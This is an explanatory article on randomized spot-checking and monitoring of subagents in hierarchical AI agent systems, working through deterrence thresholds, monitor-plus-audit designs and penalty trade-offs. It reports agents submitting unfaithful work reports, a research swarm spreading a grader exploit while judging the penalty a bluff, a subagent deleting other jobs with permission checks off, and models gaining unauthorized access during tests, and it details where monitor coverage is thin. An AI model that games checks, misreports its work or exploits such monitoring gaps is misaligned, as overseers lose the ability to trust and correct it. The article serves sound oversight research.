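# Optimal randomized spot-checking of subagents in hierarchical AI agent systems

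## Checking a sample of the work of many AI agents

Randomized spot-checking is a way of supervising work that is too plentiful to examine in full. The supervisor picks some pieces at random, examines them closely and attaches consequences to the findings. Tax authorities and factory inspectors have long worked this way. The method is also useful in AI systems where one program divides a job among dozens or hundreds of others, because a person who reread all their output would lose most of the benefit of delegating the job. The hard part is deciding how many checks to make and where to make them when the agents can anticipate the checks and adapt to them.

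Such a system is a hierarchy with an overseer at the top, supervisor agents in the middle and subagents at the bottom. The overseer is the person, team or trusted process that sets the audit policy. Supervisors hand out tasks and check the results, and subagents carry the tasks out. An audit is a thorough check of one piece of work that takes many resources, such as redoing the work or having an expert review it. A monitor is a less reliable automatic check that takes few resources and runs on all the work. A violation is work that breaks the rules or falls short of the instructions in a way the agent could have avoided, so an honest failure at an impossible task does not count.

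### How delegation hides the work

Claude Code, a coding tool from Anthropic, uses the usual arrangement. The main agent starts a subagent by sending it a message that describes a task. The subagent begins with a fresh context window (the text a language model can take into account at one time) and does not see the earlier conversation. It reads files, runs commands and sends back a summary, while everything else stays in its own context. By default, subagents can start further subagents, down to three layers below the main conversation, and 20 can run at once. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* is larger. The company says that one orchestrator directs up to 300 subagents, which report only key conclusions back to it.

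Claude Code saves each subagent's transcript in a separate file and keeps it for 30 days by default, so somebody could read the hidden work, but people have limited attention for reading it. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the term "span of control" from management research, where it means the number of workers that one manager can effectively manage. They ask how many AI agents a human expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue, and expect the answer to depend on the task and on how serious an error would be.

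In practice, overseers often read an agent's summary instead of checking its work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample of sessions between developers and coding agents and compared 435 work reports with records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%). In a separate case they describe, an agent reported that it had fixed a database's start-up. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's new routine discarded every instruction in the file it read. A report can be unfaithful in this sense without intent to deceive, but it still misinforms an overseer who reads nothing else.

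Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal delegates work to an agent who knows more about the work and may want something different. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the idea to supervisor agents and subagents. In the paper, hidden information is private information an agent has about itself before it receives the task, and hidden action is what it does out of sight afterwards. For example, a tendency left by training would be hidden information, while whether the model ran the tests it mentions is hidden action.

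Rauba and colleagues give three reasons why a supervisor agent cannot directly observe what its subagents know and do. Each agent's context window holds material that the supervisor never receives, the computation inside a model's weights is hard to interpret, and the supervisor receives only selected parts of the model's reasoning, or none of it. They recommend better screening and evaluation before delegation to address hidden information, and better monitoring and feedback tied to outcomes to address hidden action. Spot-checks mainly address hidden action.

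### Why a subagent may cut corners

None of this would matter much if subagents always shared the overseer's goals, but researchers disagree about how far they do. Rauba and colleagues cite experiments in which language models schemed, meaning that they covertly pursued their own goals. Tomašev and colleagues think most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, and put more weight on reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in an imperfect reward signal. An overseer can plan audits without settling this dispute, because more ordinary causes are enough to produce bad work.

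Cost is one of them. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, model an agent that privately chooses which language model to use and how many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) to spend. The principal sees only the quality of the output. Quality rises with the number of tokens x and then levels off, following M(1 − e^(−kx)), where M is the best quality the model can reach and k is how fast it gets there. The agent receives a share α of the value and pays c per token. It therefore stops at

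x = (1/k) · ln(αMk / c).

An agent that received the full value would spend (1/k) · ln(1/α) more tokens, and one whose share is c/(Mk) or less spends none. Agents skimp because the contract gives them only a share of the value, even if they have no ill will. A subagent inside one company's system doesn't pay for its own tokens, but training that rewards quick or cheap completion could plausibly make it skimp too.

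Blurred responsibility is another cause. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager agent and eight coders on the same jobs. The agents in the team had no conflicting goals. One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, where catching more cases means spending more money. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote the program. With the two weakest models, it was about one and five points lower. Agents in teams were less likely to look for failures of the whole system, and more likely to ignore a failure or explain it away when they saw one. A coder that behaves this way may have followed its instructions exactly, so an audit of its one task could find nothing wrong.

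### Cheating among DeepMind's mathematics agents

In a 2026 Google DeepMind experiment, violations spread among agents that had explicit orders not to cheat. The paper is *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, and the details here come from two published accounts of it. The researchers set 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in a form that software can check. The agents were peers, with no supervisor agents. They had a bulletin board, private messages and a shared library that displayed every accepted proof. The researchers warned them that any attempt to get round the checking would be detected and receive zero credit.

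According to Clark's AI research newsletter, *Import AI 472*, the agents solved 37 problems correctly in just under an hour. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Over the next 27 minutes, the exploit spread through the library, and the swarm "solved" the remaining 34 problems. About 9% of the agents used the exploit without qualms, 5% hesitated or refused before joining in, 24% refused and protested, and 62% never noticed it.

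The second account, The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, describes what influenced the 5%. One agent saw bogus proofs pass without consequence and reasoned that the threat "now appears to be a bluff". Honesty had also become a disadvantage, because each problem closed for good once any agent had submitted an accepted answer. Only the faulty grader enforced the threat, and nobody was reading the feedback channel where the protesters sent their complaints. The behaviour recurred in independent runs.

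The agents that changed their minds are the most interesting to a designer of spot-checks, because they compared a stated penalty with what they saw happen to others and acted on the comparison. However, the experiment had no random audits, so we don't know whether real audits would have deterred those agents, and the 9% might have cheated anyway.

### A running example

The trade-offs are easier to follow with figures attached. The ones below are illustrative; no real system supplied them.

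| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Overseer | 1 |
| Supervisor agents | 5 |
| Subagents | 20 per supervisor agent, 100 in all |
| Tasks | 10 per subagent per day, 1,000 in all |
| Cost of one audit to the overseer | 1 |
| Cost of one undetected violation to the overseer | 50 |
| Gain to the subagent from an undetected violation | 1 |
| Penalty when an audit reports a violation (L) | 9 |
| Probability that an audit of a violation finds it: detection power (d) | 0.8 |
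| Probability that an audit of sound work reports a violation: false-alarm rate (f) | 0.05 |

The overseer's costs are in different units from the subagent's gains and losses. The 9 and the 1 measure value to the subagent, either in its own terms or in training reward, and only their ratio matters. The audit rate, q, is the probability that a given task is audited. Auditing every task (q = 1) would cost 1,000 a day, and the audits would still miss a fifth of the violations and wrongly flag one in twenty sound tasks.

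The 100 subagents are copies of one model, so their decisions are less independent than those of 100 separate decision makers. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a trial in which 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their code the same name. If one copy exploits a loophole, most of the others may exploit it on the same day.

### Deterring, catching and estimating

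A random audit can deter violations, catch them, or help to estimate how common they are. Tax authorities use random audits for all three purposes. In *The Revenue Administration Gap Analysis Program*, a manual from the International Monetary Fund, Thackray, Jennings and Knudsen (2021) recommend them as the most robust way to estimate how much income tax goes unpaid. They add that random audits bring in extra revenue and can be a stronger deterrent when the tax authority publishes its audit plan. Of 35 OECD countries that reported random audits in 2017, only 14 used the results to estimate unpaid tax.

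Suppose that in the running example 5% of tasks, or 50 a day, contain a violation, and that the overseer audits 100 tasks at random. On average the audits cover five violations and find four. If the overseer can correct those four in time, the audits save 200 and cost 100, while the other 46 violations still cost 2,300. An audit rate high enough that every subagent would expect to lose by violating would save the whole 2,500, including the losses on tasks that nobody audits. A small sample is appealing mostly because it can deter violations in this way.

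Finding at least one violation is much easier than finding most of them. If a share p of audits turns up a failure, n audits turn up at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for checking whether staff still understand research that AI has done for them, applies this formula to a quarterly budget. At a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. In the running example, p is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, so 100 audits have about a 98% chance of finding at least one violation. That is good enough if a single detected violation triggers a wider investigation, but it gives poor protection if each missed violation does separate damage.

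The raw count of reported violations gives a misleading estimate of the violation rate. About 95 of the same 100 audits cover sound tasks, and false alarms on those add nearly five reports to the four correct ones. An overseer who divided all the reports by the number of audits would estimate a violation rate of almost 9% instead of 5%. How cases are found also matters. Yang and colleagues learned what unfaithful claims look like by sorting 339 that users had challenged and agents had then admitted, but they needed a separate random sample to estimate how often reports contain one.

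These uses call for different ways of choosing tasks. Catching bad work favours checking the tasks that look riskiest. Estimating how common it is requires every task to have a known chance of selection above zero. Thackray and colleagues warn that scaling up from audits of suspicious taxpayers would probably overstate the problem. Deterring bad work requires agents to believe in the audit rate without knowing which tasks will be checked. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends adding random audits to those triggered by a monitor, so that agents do not learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

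### Deterrence and correction

For audits to deter an agent, it must expect before it acts that it may be audited, and it must care about the penalty. *Blindfold* (2026), a study of how to keep the audit draw secret from language-model agents, cites a result by Gans and Holden that random oversight deters a utility-maximizing agent only if the agent also cannot learn the outcome of the draw before acting. A subagent that is still working can change course if the draw leaks, whereas the ballots in an election audit are already fixed when sampling starts.

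Correction can work even if the model has no notion that audits exist, because training on the audit's verdict adjusts the model's weights and makes the violation less likely next time. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) say a model has an incentive toward a behaviour when the training signal makes that behaviour more probable, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. They trained a small coding model together with an auditor model, adjusting the rewards of both during training, and cut hallucinations on programming benchmarks by as much as 52%.

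The difference matters in practice because a new subagent starts each task with a fresh context. Unless it has persistent memory, it has no record of the penalty that an earlier subagent incurred. The penalty can influence it through instructions that describe the audit policy, or through training that has already changed its weights. DeepMind's agents took the risk of detection into account, so anticipation is at least possible for current models.

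### Best responses and equilibrium

In game theory, a best response is the action that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what the other players do. A player using a mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with set probabilities, as an overseer does by auditing each task with probability q. In an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others'.

If the overseer audits everything and the penalty is steep enough, the subagents' best response is to comply. The audits then find no real violations, so the overseer's best response is to stop auditing, which gives the subagents a reason to violate again. Game theorists call this an inspection game. Agarwal and colleagues derive the same cycle for one "solver", which does the work, and one auditor. In the usual case, the only equilibrium is mixed. The auditor audits with a probability equal to the solver's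 extra gain from misbehaving, divided by the gap between the solver's reward for good work and its reward when caught. The researchers also show that when models learn in small steps, their behavior need not settle at this equilibrium, which is why the researchers keep adjusting the rewards during training.

No published work appears to solve the whole problem of dividing a limited number of random audits within and across the levels of a hierarchy whose members respond to them, but some papers solve parts of it. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) let a principal commit to an audit probability for each kind of claim, as a benefits agency might for applicants who declare different amounts of savings. They compute near-optimal probabilities, assuming that the agents settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the principal. Their model has many agents but only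 one level, and nobody audits the auditors. Agarwal and colleagues model an auditor with its own incentives, but it checks only one solver. *BRA-Audit* (2026) spreads a fixed budget over a whole network of agents, but it chooses where to audit by ranking how much each audit would reduce exposure to unsafe work, rather than choosing at random. The rest of the solution has to come from the economics of law enforcement, the theory of inspection games, field studies of taxpayers and firms, and experiments on AI agents.

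## Deciding which work a random sample can protect

The overseer first decides which work to leave to random audits. Random audits suit small, recurring harms that somebody can undo. An action that could do serious and permanent damage needs a check every time, before it takes effect. If even the worst error would cost less than an audit, a monitor alone is usually enough. To sort the work, the overseer needs to know whether it can reverse an error, how large the worst single loss could be, how often the same kind of task recurs, and what an audit costs.

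### Catching a repeated violation

The chance that a random audit catches any one violation is qd, the audit rate times the detection power. If the overseer draws each task independently and the audits err independently, the chance of missing all of k violations is (1 − qd)^k. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − qd)^k.

Suppose the overseer in the running example audits 5% of tasks with a detection power of 0.8, so qd is 0.04. The overseer then has about a 34% chance of catching at least one violation if there are ten, and about an 87% chance if there are 50.

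The average number of violations up to and including the first catch comes from adding up the chances that the run gets that far. The first violation always counts, the second counts if the first escaped, and so on:

1 + (1 − qd) + (1 − qd)² + … = 1/(qd).

In the example, this average is 25. The first catch comes by the 17th violation about half the time, but in 36% of cases the first 25 violations all go undetected.

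This is adequate for small harms. The 24 violations that escape before an average first catch cause the overseer a loss of 24 × 50 = 1,200. If 5% of the 1,000 daily tasks contain a violation, the first catch comes after about half a day. Because the subagents are copies of one model, that catch may expose a fault that many of them share, which the overseer can then fix. The 1,200 is a one-off loss, only slightly more than the cost of auditing every task for one day.

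The formula overstates the chance of detection if the auditor consistently misses some kinds of violation. A detection power of 0.8 could mean that the auditor always recognizes 80% of the kinds of violation and never recognizes the other 20%. The chance of catching at least one of 50 violations of the same kind is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.95^50), or about 74% instead of 87%, and more repetitions cannot raise it above 80%. This matters most when the subagents all commit the same kind of violation.

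### One irreversible harm

If there is only one violation, the audit has a 4% chance of catching it. An audit done after the work protects even less than that figure suggests, because catching a subagent that deleted the only copy of a database does not restore the database. The prospect of an audit may deter some agents, but it won't stop one that misjudges its chance of being caught.

A check before the action takes effect can prevent the loss. If a task contains a violation with probability v, and the violation would cost H, the check prevents an expected loss of vdH. It pays for itself when

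v > c/(dH),

where c is the cost of the check. In the running example, c is 1 and H is 50, so the break-even point is one violation in 40 tasks. For an action that could cost 50,000, it is one in 40,000. An overseer can rarely be confident that violations are rarer than that, so it should check such actions every time.

Under the same inequality, the overseer has little reason to sample. If checking one task of a given kind saves more than it costs, so does checking the next, so the overseer should check every task of that kind, or none if checking costs more than it saves. With violations in 5% of tasks, auditing everything in the running example would cost 1,000 a day and save 2,000, if the overseer had the capacity and could correct what it found. Sampling makes sense when capacity is short, when the overseer does not know v, or when the threat of an audit can push v below the break-even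 point.

Irreversible actions seem to be a small share of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls, which are requests by a model to run a command or use other software. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Claude made these judgments with limited knowledge of the customers' systems.

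A small share of calls can still affect a large share of tasks. If each task involves 50 calls, and each call independently has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about a third of tasks contain at least one irreversible action. Attaching the check to that action is therefore better than attaching it to the whole task. For example, a subagent could write and test a customer email freely, and stop for approval only before sending it.

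Anthropic has a cheaper substitute for a human approver, a classifier that evaluates each action before it runs. A fast filter first gives a one-word verdict, and the classifier reasons at length only about the actions that the filter flags. This monitor covers every action but misses more than an audit would. For the few actions that could do permanent damage, the overseer can add a full audit or withhold permission altogether.

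### Drawing a fixed number of items

An overseer with the staff for exactly 50 audits a day may prefer to draw exactly 50 tasks, without drawing any task twice. Statisticians call this sampling without replacement. If k of N items are bad and the overseer examines n of them, the chance that the sample contains no bad item is

C(N − k, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If an examination always recognizes a bad item, one minus this ratio is the chance of a catch. It is slightly higher than under independent draws, because each sound item that the overseer removes leaves a larger share of bad ones behind. With 50 violations among 1,000 tasks and a detection power of 0.8, drawing exactly 50 tasks raises the chance of a catch from 87.0% to 87.5%. The difference grows when the sample is a large part of a small batch.

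Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, use this formula to spot-check outsourced AI work. Their system, AFTune, is for a customer who pays a cloud company to fine-tune or run a model but cannot see the model's weights. It divides the computation into blocks, and in training each block covers a few layers of the network over a few steps. During the run, the company sends the customer cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints that change if the data change) of the values at the edges of each block. Afterwards, the customer picks blocks at random, and a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the company cannot tamper with, recomputes them and checks the results against the hashes. If the company has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks, a sample of 10 has about a 65% chance of exposing the tampering.

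The chance of catching cheating depends heavily on how many blocks it must affect. For Llama-3.1-8B, Jin, Zhang and colleagues calculate that a 5% sample would have a 99.3% chance of exposing a company that skipped half the training steps. But a company that altered 10% of the parameters at a single step could confine the change to one block, and then even a sample of half the blocks would have only a 50% chance of catching it. A company that understands the system will therefore concentrate its cheating in as few blocks as possible.

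When a particular kind of cheating must appear in known places, random checks can focus there. Poisoned training data, for example, has to pass through the blocks that take in the data. In one case with at least 22 affected blocks, checking 10% of the input blocks would give a 90% chance of catching it. The researchers suggest that extremely risk-averse customers check every block.

AFTune's auditor can recompute a block and compare the numbers, which most overseers cannot do. If the numbers are precise enough, an audit of a tampered block will nearly always reveal the tampering. A subagent's research summary or software design has no single right answer to recompute, so an audit is less likely to catch bad work.

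### A monitor on everything and audits on some

When subagents produce too much work to audit in full, the overseer can run a monitor on all of it, then audit whatever the monitor flags and a random sample of the rest. Suppose that in the running example the monitor flags 60% of violations and 5% of sound tasks. On a day with 50 violations, it flags 30 of them and about 48 sound tasks. With a budget of 100 audits, the overseer can audit all 78 flagged tasks and another 22 drawn at random from the remaining 922.

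The audits of flagged tasks find 24 violations, and the random ones find fewer than one on average. A hundred purely random audits would have found four in total. In general, if the monitor flags a share m of violations, and the overseer audits every flagged task and a share q of the others, the chance of catching a given violation is

d(m + (1 − m)q).

Here it is about 49%.

An overseer that wanted only to catch as many violations as possible today might drop the 22 random audits, since they find less than one violation. The audits matter over time because subagents may learn which violations the monitor misses, or training may favor those violations because nothing penalizes them. For a violation that the monitor never flags, m is zero and the chance of a catch falls to qd, about 2% in this example. Without the random sample, that chance would be zero, and the overseer would have no way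 to learn what the monitor was missing.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer chain of checks for the company's internal traffic. It starts with activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The later stages are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and, finally, a human response. The company also audits current internal traffic to evaluate the monitoring.

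### When more detection congests human review

A more sensitive monitor can make the results worse. Suppose the overseer switches to one that flags 80% of violations but also 20% of sound tasks. It now flags 40 violations and 190 sound tasks each day. All 100 audits go to flagged tasks, leaving none for the random sample. They cover fewer than half of the flagged tasks and find about 14 violations instead of 24.

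Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) show in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* how congestion can also weaken deterrence. In their model, a regulator commits to a detection technology, and a firm decides whether to do something harmful. If the regulator detects and sanctions the conduct, the firm can stop, or it can pay to redesign the conduct into a modified violation that the regulator has to detect again.

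Because the sanctions are limited, the game has three equilibria: the firm complies fully, does harm until the regulator recognizes it, or keeps redesigning its violation. Better AI monitoring can move the firm from repeated redesign to stopping once the harm is recognized, but only if the regulator's investment crosses a threshold. Below the threshold, more monitoring may create more enforcement work without reducing the total harm, because the regulator keeps detecting new versions of the same violation. If the firm also uses AI to make redesign easier, the threshold rises. When people with limited time must review what the AI flags, the monitor's false positive rate matters as much as how intensively it monitors.

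The paper is a theoretical model of firms, and a subagent with no memory between tasks may not redesign its shortcuts in response to penalties. But the paper's assumption that redesign is easy may fit AI systems well, since a model can write a new version of a forbidden shortcut in seconds. If penalties only lead subagents to replace one shortcut with another, a somewhat better monitor could produce more enforcement cases without making the work any safer.

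Congestion can happen without any strategic response. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a backlog in the company's checks on its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks it uses to train models by reward. Automated review flagged faulty environments, and a person had to rule on each one. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It froze changes to them for roughly a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training longer.

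### How much agent activity the monitors cover

The two-stage design assumes that the monitor reads everything, but at Anthropic it reads only part of the traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report on February to July, lists the shares of internal traffic that two monitors read after the fact. One reads only the model's output, and the other also reads the prompt. The last column of the table below applies 1/(qd) to those shares, on the generous assumption that a monitor recognizes every violation it reads. A scaffold is the software that lets a model act as an agent.

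| Internal traffic | What the monitor sees | Share it reads | Average number of violations up to the first catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from common agent scaffolds | Output only | 100% | 1 |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% | 20 |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding scaffolds | Prompt and output | 25% | 4 |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% | 500 |
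| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently | 5,000 |

Roughly half of the text from agent scaffolds reaches the second monitor at some point. After another automated stage filters out false positives, researchers manually review about 50 records of agent activity a week. The company concentrates its monitoring on the actions most likely to matter, which is consistent with the criteria above. A rate of 0.2% might eventually reveal a bad habit that recurs thousands of times, but it gives almost no protection against a single serious act.

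A random sample cannot include activity that was never recorded. The same blog post describes a case in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Neither the company's logs nor its automated monitoring covered that employee's AI use. Because of outdated instructions, the main agent started subagents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. The deletion alerted people to the problem. Anthropic believes that the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

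Evaluations were another gap. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. Before then, it had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since added a classifier that blocks an attempted escape from a test environment before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It has also extended after-the-fact monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of its frontier agents.

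Being able to stop an agent is different from reading its work. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system connected to every job in which a model produces output on the company's research infrastructure. The system can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That is fast enough to interrupt a long series of small violations, but too slow to stop a subagent from deleting a directory, which can take less than a second.

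## Setting the audit rate and the penalty for one subagent

Random audits deter a subagent only if the audit rate is high enough. The required rate depends on how much the subagent gains from a violation and how much it loses if caught. The calculation below assumes that the subagent knows the rate, believes the overseer will keep to it, and cares only about its average payoff.

### The deterrence threshold

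Let G be the subagent's gain from an undetected violation. The overseer catches the violation with probability qd. The subagent then loses the gain and also pays the penalty L, so violating is worth, on average,

(1 − qd)G − qdL.

Honest work brings no such gain, and it carries a small risk of its own. With probability qf, an audit takes place and wrongly reports a violation, so honest work is worth

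−qfL.

Honest work is at least as good as violating when −qfL ≥ (1 − qd)G − qdL. Collecting the terms in q gives q[d(G + L) − fL] ≥ G. If the bracket is positive, the condition becomes

q ≥ G / (d(G + L) − fL).

The right-hand side is the deterrence threshold. In the running example, G is 1, L is 9, d is 0.8 and f is 0.05. The bracket is 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 9 = 7.55, so the threshold is 1/7.55, or about 13.2%. At 1,000 tasks a day, this is about 132 audits a day.

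With 100 audits a day, a subagent would still gain 0.2 on average from a violation and lose 0.045 from honest work. The 100 subagents are copies of one model, so they would all have the same incentive to violate. Another 33 audits a day would remove it for all of them.

The threshold is sensitive to audit quality. If audits found only half of the violations, it would rise to 1/4.55, or about 22%. Perfect audits, with no misses and no false alarms, would lower it to 10%. At the threshold the subagent is indifferent, so a cautious overseer would audit somewhat more often, perhaps at a rate of 15%. But if the true detection power were 0.7 instead of 0.8, the threshold would be 15.3%, and a 15% rate would be too low.

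Sometimes no rate is high enough. Auditing every task (q = 1) deters a violation only if

G ≤ d(G + L) − fL.

With the example's penalty and false-alarm rate, this fails whenever d is below 0.145. It also fails at the original detection power if the violation is worth more than 33.75 to the subagent. No audit rate deters a kind of violation the auditor never recognizes, because d is then zero.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) applies a similar calculation to language-model agents. In its model, a trader agent proposes a deal and supports it with claims that a risk-manager agent can audit. The trader gains V if a deal that breaks the rules goes through, and loses L if an audit exposes a misleading claim. When honest and misleading reports take equal effort to write, misreporting no longer benefits the trader once the chance of detection reaches V/(V + L), the threshold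 given above for the case without false alarms. If the honest report takes more effort, the chance has to be higher. (The inequality printed in the paper swaps the two effort terms, but the correct version follows from the paper's payoffs.) In an experiment with two GPT-4.1 agents, the risk manager approved few bad deals at any audit intensity, so the results don't show whether such agents change their behavior at a threshold.

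G is the advantage of violating over the best honest alternative, so it can change when that alternative does. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) studies applicants who can either earn a qualification or fake one. In its example, earning a credential costs 0.6 and faking a statement of assets costs 0.2. An applicant who is caught loses 2, which includes the lost acceptance. Faking saves 0.4, so a detection probability of 0.4/2, or 20%, is enough to deter it. If the credential cost only 0.4 to earn, 10% would be enough. An overseer may be able to lower the required detection probability by giving subagents better tools or more time, which would make honest work easier.

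### Deterring shirking

A subagent that skips work faces a slightly different choice. Let c now be the effort that honest work costs, and W the reward for completing the task. Ignoring false alarms, honest work is worth W − c. A shirker saves the effort, but if an audit catches it, it forfeits the reward and pays the penalty, so shirking is worth (1 − qd)W − qdL. Honest work is at least as good when

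q ≥ c / (d(W + L)).

Suppose the effort is worth 1 and the reward 5, in the same units as the penalty of 9. The threshold is then 1/(0.8 × 14), or about 8.9%. If honest workers also lose the reward and receive the penalty after a false alarm, d − f replaces d in the formula, and the threshold rises to about 9.5%.

The overseer can deter this shirking without any penalty. If it only rejects the bad work it finds, L is zero and the threshold is c/(dW), or 25%. Rejection deters a shirker because getting caught forfeits the W − c it would have earned from honest work. Rejection alone cannot deter a violation that risks only its own gain, because a violator that gets caught ends up no worse off than if it had been honest. With L at zero, such a violation is worth (1 − qd)G more than honest work, which is positive unless detection is certain.

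Rejection can deter other violations if it covers the whole task. Suppose a subagent would earn 5 for honest work and can add 1 by breaking a rule. If it loses all 6 when caught, the threshold audit rate without false alarms is 1/(0.8 × 6), or about 21%. But rejection does not deter shirking if the subagent can redo the task for the full reward. A shirker that gets caught then puts in only the effort that honest work would have required, and one that escapes still saves that effort.

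### The case for rare audits and large penalties

Audits use the overseer's resources, while raising a penalty may use almost none, which suggests making the penalty very large and auditing very rarely. The table shows how rarely the overseer in the running example could audit as the penalty grows. Its last two columns assume that deterrence works and all 1,000 daily tasks are sound.

| Penalty (L) | Deterrence threshold | Audits per day | False reports per day | Total penalties for sound work per day |
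|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 645 | 32 | 32 |
| 9 | 13.2% | 132 | 6.6 | 60 |
| 99 | 1.3% | 13 | 0.67 | 66 |
| 999 | 0.13% | 1.3 | 0.07 | 67 |

The economist Gary Becker made the general argument in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968). He considers offenders who respond only to the expected punishment, which is the probability of conviction times the severity of the punishment. If the government halves the probability and doubles the punishment, the number of offenses stays the same, but the government spends less on catching offenders. It can repeat this step, so the total loss to society is smallest when the probability is close to zero and the punishment is correspondingly severe. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, compare a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection to a $10,000 fine with a 10% chance. Both cost an offender $1,000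 on average, but the second needs much less enforcement.

Becker did not think the argument settled the matter, because it fails if offenders like risk. Such offenders respond more to the probability of punishment than to its severity. Becker cited estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States that seemed to fit this pattern, and noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict. A similar problem would arise with a subagent that treated a penalty of 99 as only five times as bad as a penalty of 9. The threshold at the larger penalty would then be about 2.9% instead of 1.3%. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI agents respond more to frequent audits or to severe penalties.

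The theory of costly state verification, which deals with private information that others can check only at a cost, explains more precisely why audits should be random. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) analyzes a contract such as one between a firm and its investor. Only the firm knows its income, and it pays the investor less when it reports a bad year. One way to keep the firm honest is to verify every report of a bad year and take all its income if it lied.

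This is more checking than the investor needs. A firm that had a good year strictly prefers to tell the truth, because it would lose everything by lying. The investor can therefore verify reports of a bad year with a probability somewhat below one, and the firm will still report honestly. Both sides can gain, because they spend less on verification. Townsend adds that if losing everything is infinitely bad for the firm, the probability of verification can be arbitrarily close to zero. This is close to Becker's conclusion and depends just as heavily on the severity of the penalty.

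An overseer that followed the last row of the table would audit about one task a day. That might deter a subagent that fits the assumptions exactly. But if the subagents do not fit them, the overseer would take a long time to find out, because one audit a day catches few violations and gives a poor estimate of how common they are.

### Risk aversion and false alarms

Someone who is risk averse would rather lose $1,000 for certain than take a 10% chance of losing $10,000. *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1979) shows that the best fine for such people is generally below the maximum. A rare, very large fine deters them, but it exposes those who commit the act anyway to a large risk. Bearing that risk reduces social welfare, and the loss can outweigh the savings on enforcement.

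The objection matters only if somebody faces the penalty. In their later survey, Polinsky and Shavell explain that when people can avoid a fine by meeting a standard of conduct, and the authorities never make mistakes, those who are deterred bear no risk of being fined. The cheapest policy is then the largest possible penalty with the lowest probability that deters, even for people who are risk-averse. A subagent can by definition avoid committing a violation, so if audits were error-free, the subagent's risk aversion would make it easier to deter but would not justify a smaller penalty.

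False alarms change this because they expose honest subagents to the penalty too. They also weaken deterrence, since honesty protects a subagent less. In the running example, the threshold rises from 12.5% without false alarms to about 16% if audits wrongly report a fifth of sound tasks. Even so, Polinsky and Shavell point out that mistakes alone do not overturn Becker's conclusion. If people are indifferent to risk, the authorities can still save money by raising the fine and checking less. The table shows why, since the total penalties for sound work hardly change between a penalty of 9 and one of 999, although they fall on far fewer tasks.

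That concentration is harmful if one huge mistaken penalty does more damage than many small ones. Suppose the damage from a false report rises with the square of the penalty. Raising the penalty from 9 to 99 would then cut false reports from 6.6 a day to 0.67 but make the total damage about twelve times as large. A very large negative reward for sound work might do this kind of damage to a trained model by teaching it to avoid good methods.

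Ebrahimi and Franceschetti model a firm that screens applicants, and compare combinations of detection probability and penalty that are each just enough to deter the same applicant from faking. A firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations chooses the largest penalty allowed and the least detection. If that harm rises ever faster with the penalty, a planner who counts it can do better with a smaller penalty and more detection. If the harm rises with the square of the penalty, the planner's best penalty does not depend on how much an applicant gains by faking, so a larger gain calls for more frequent audits at the same penalty.

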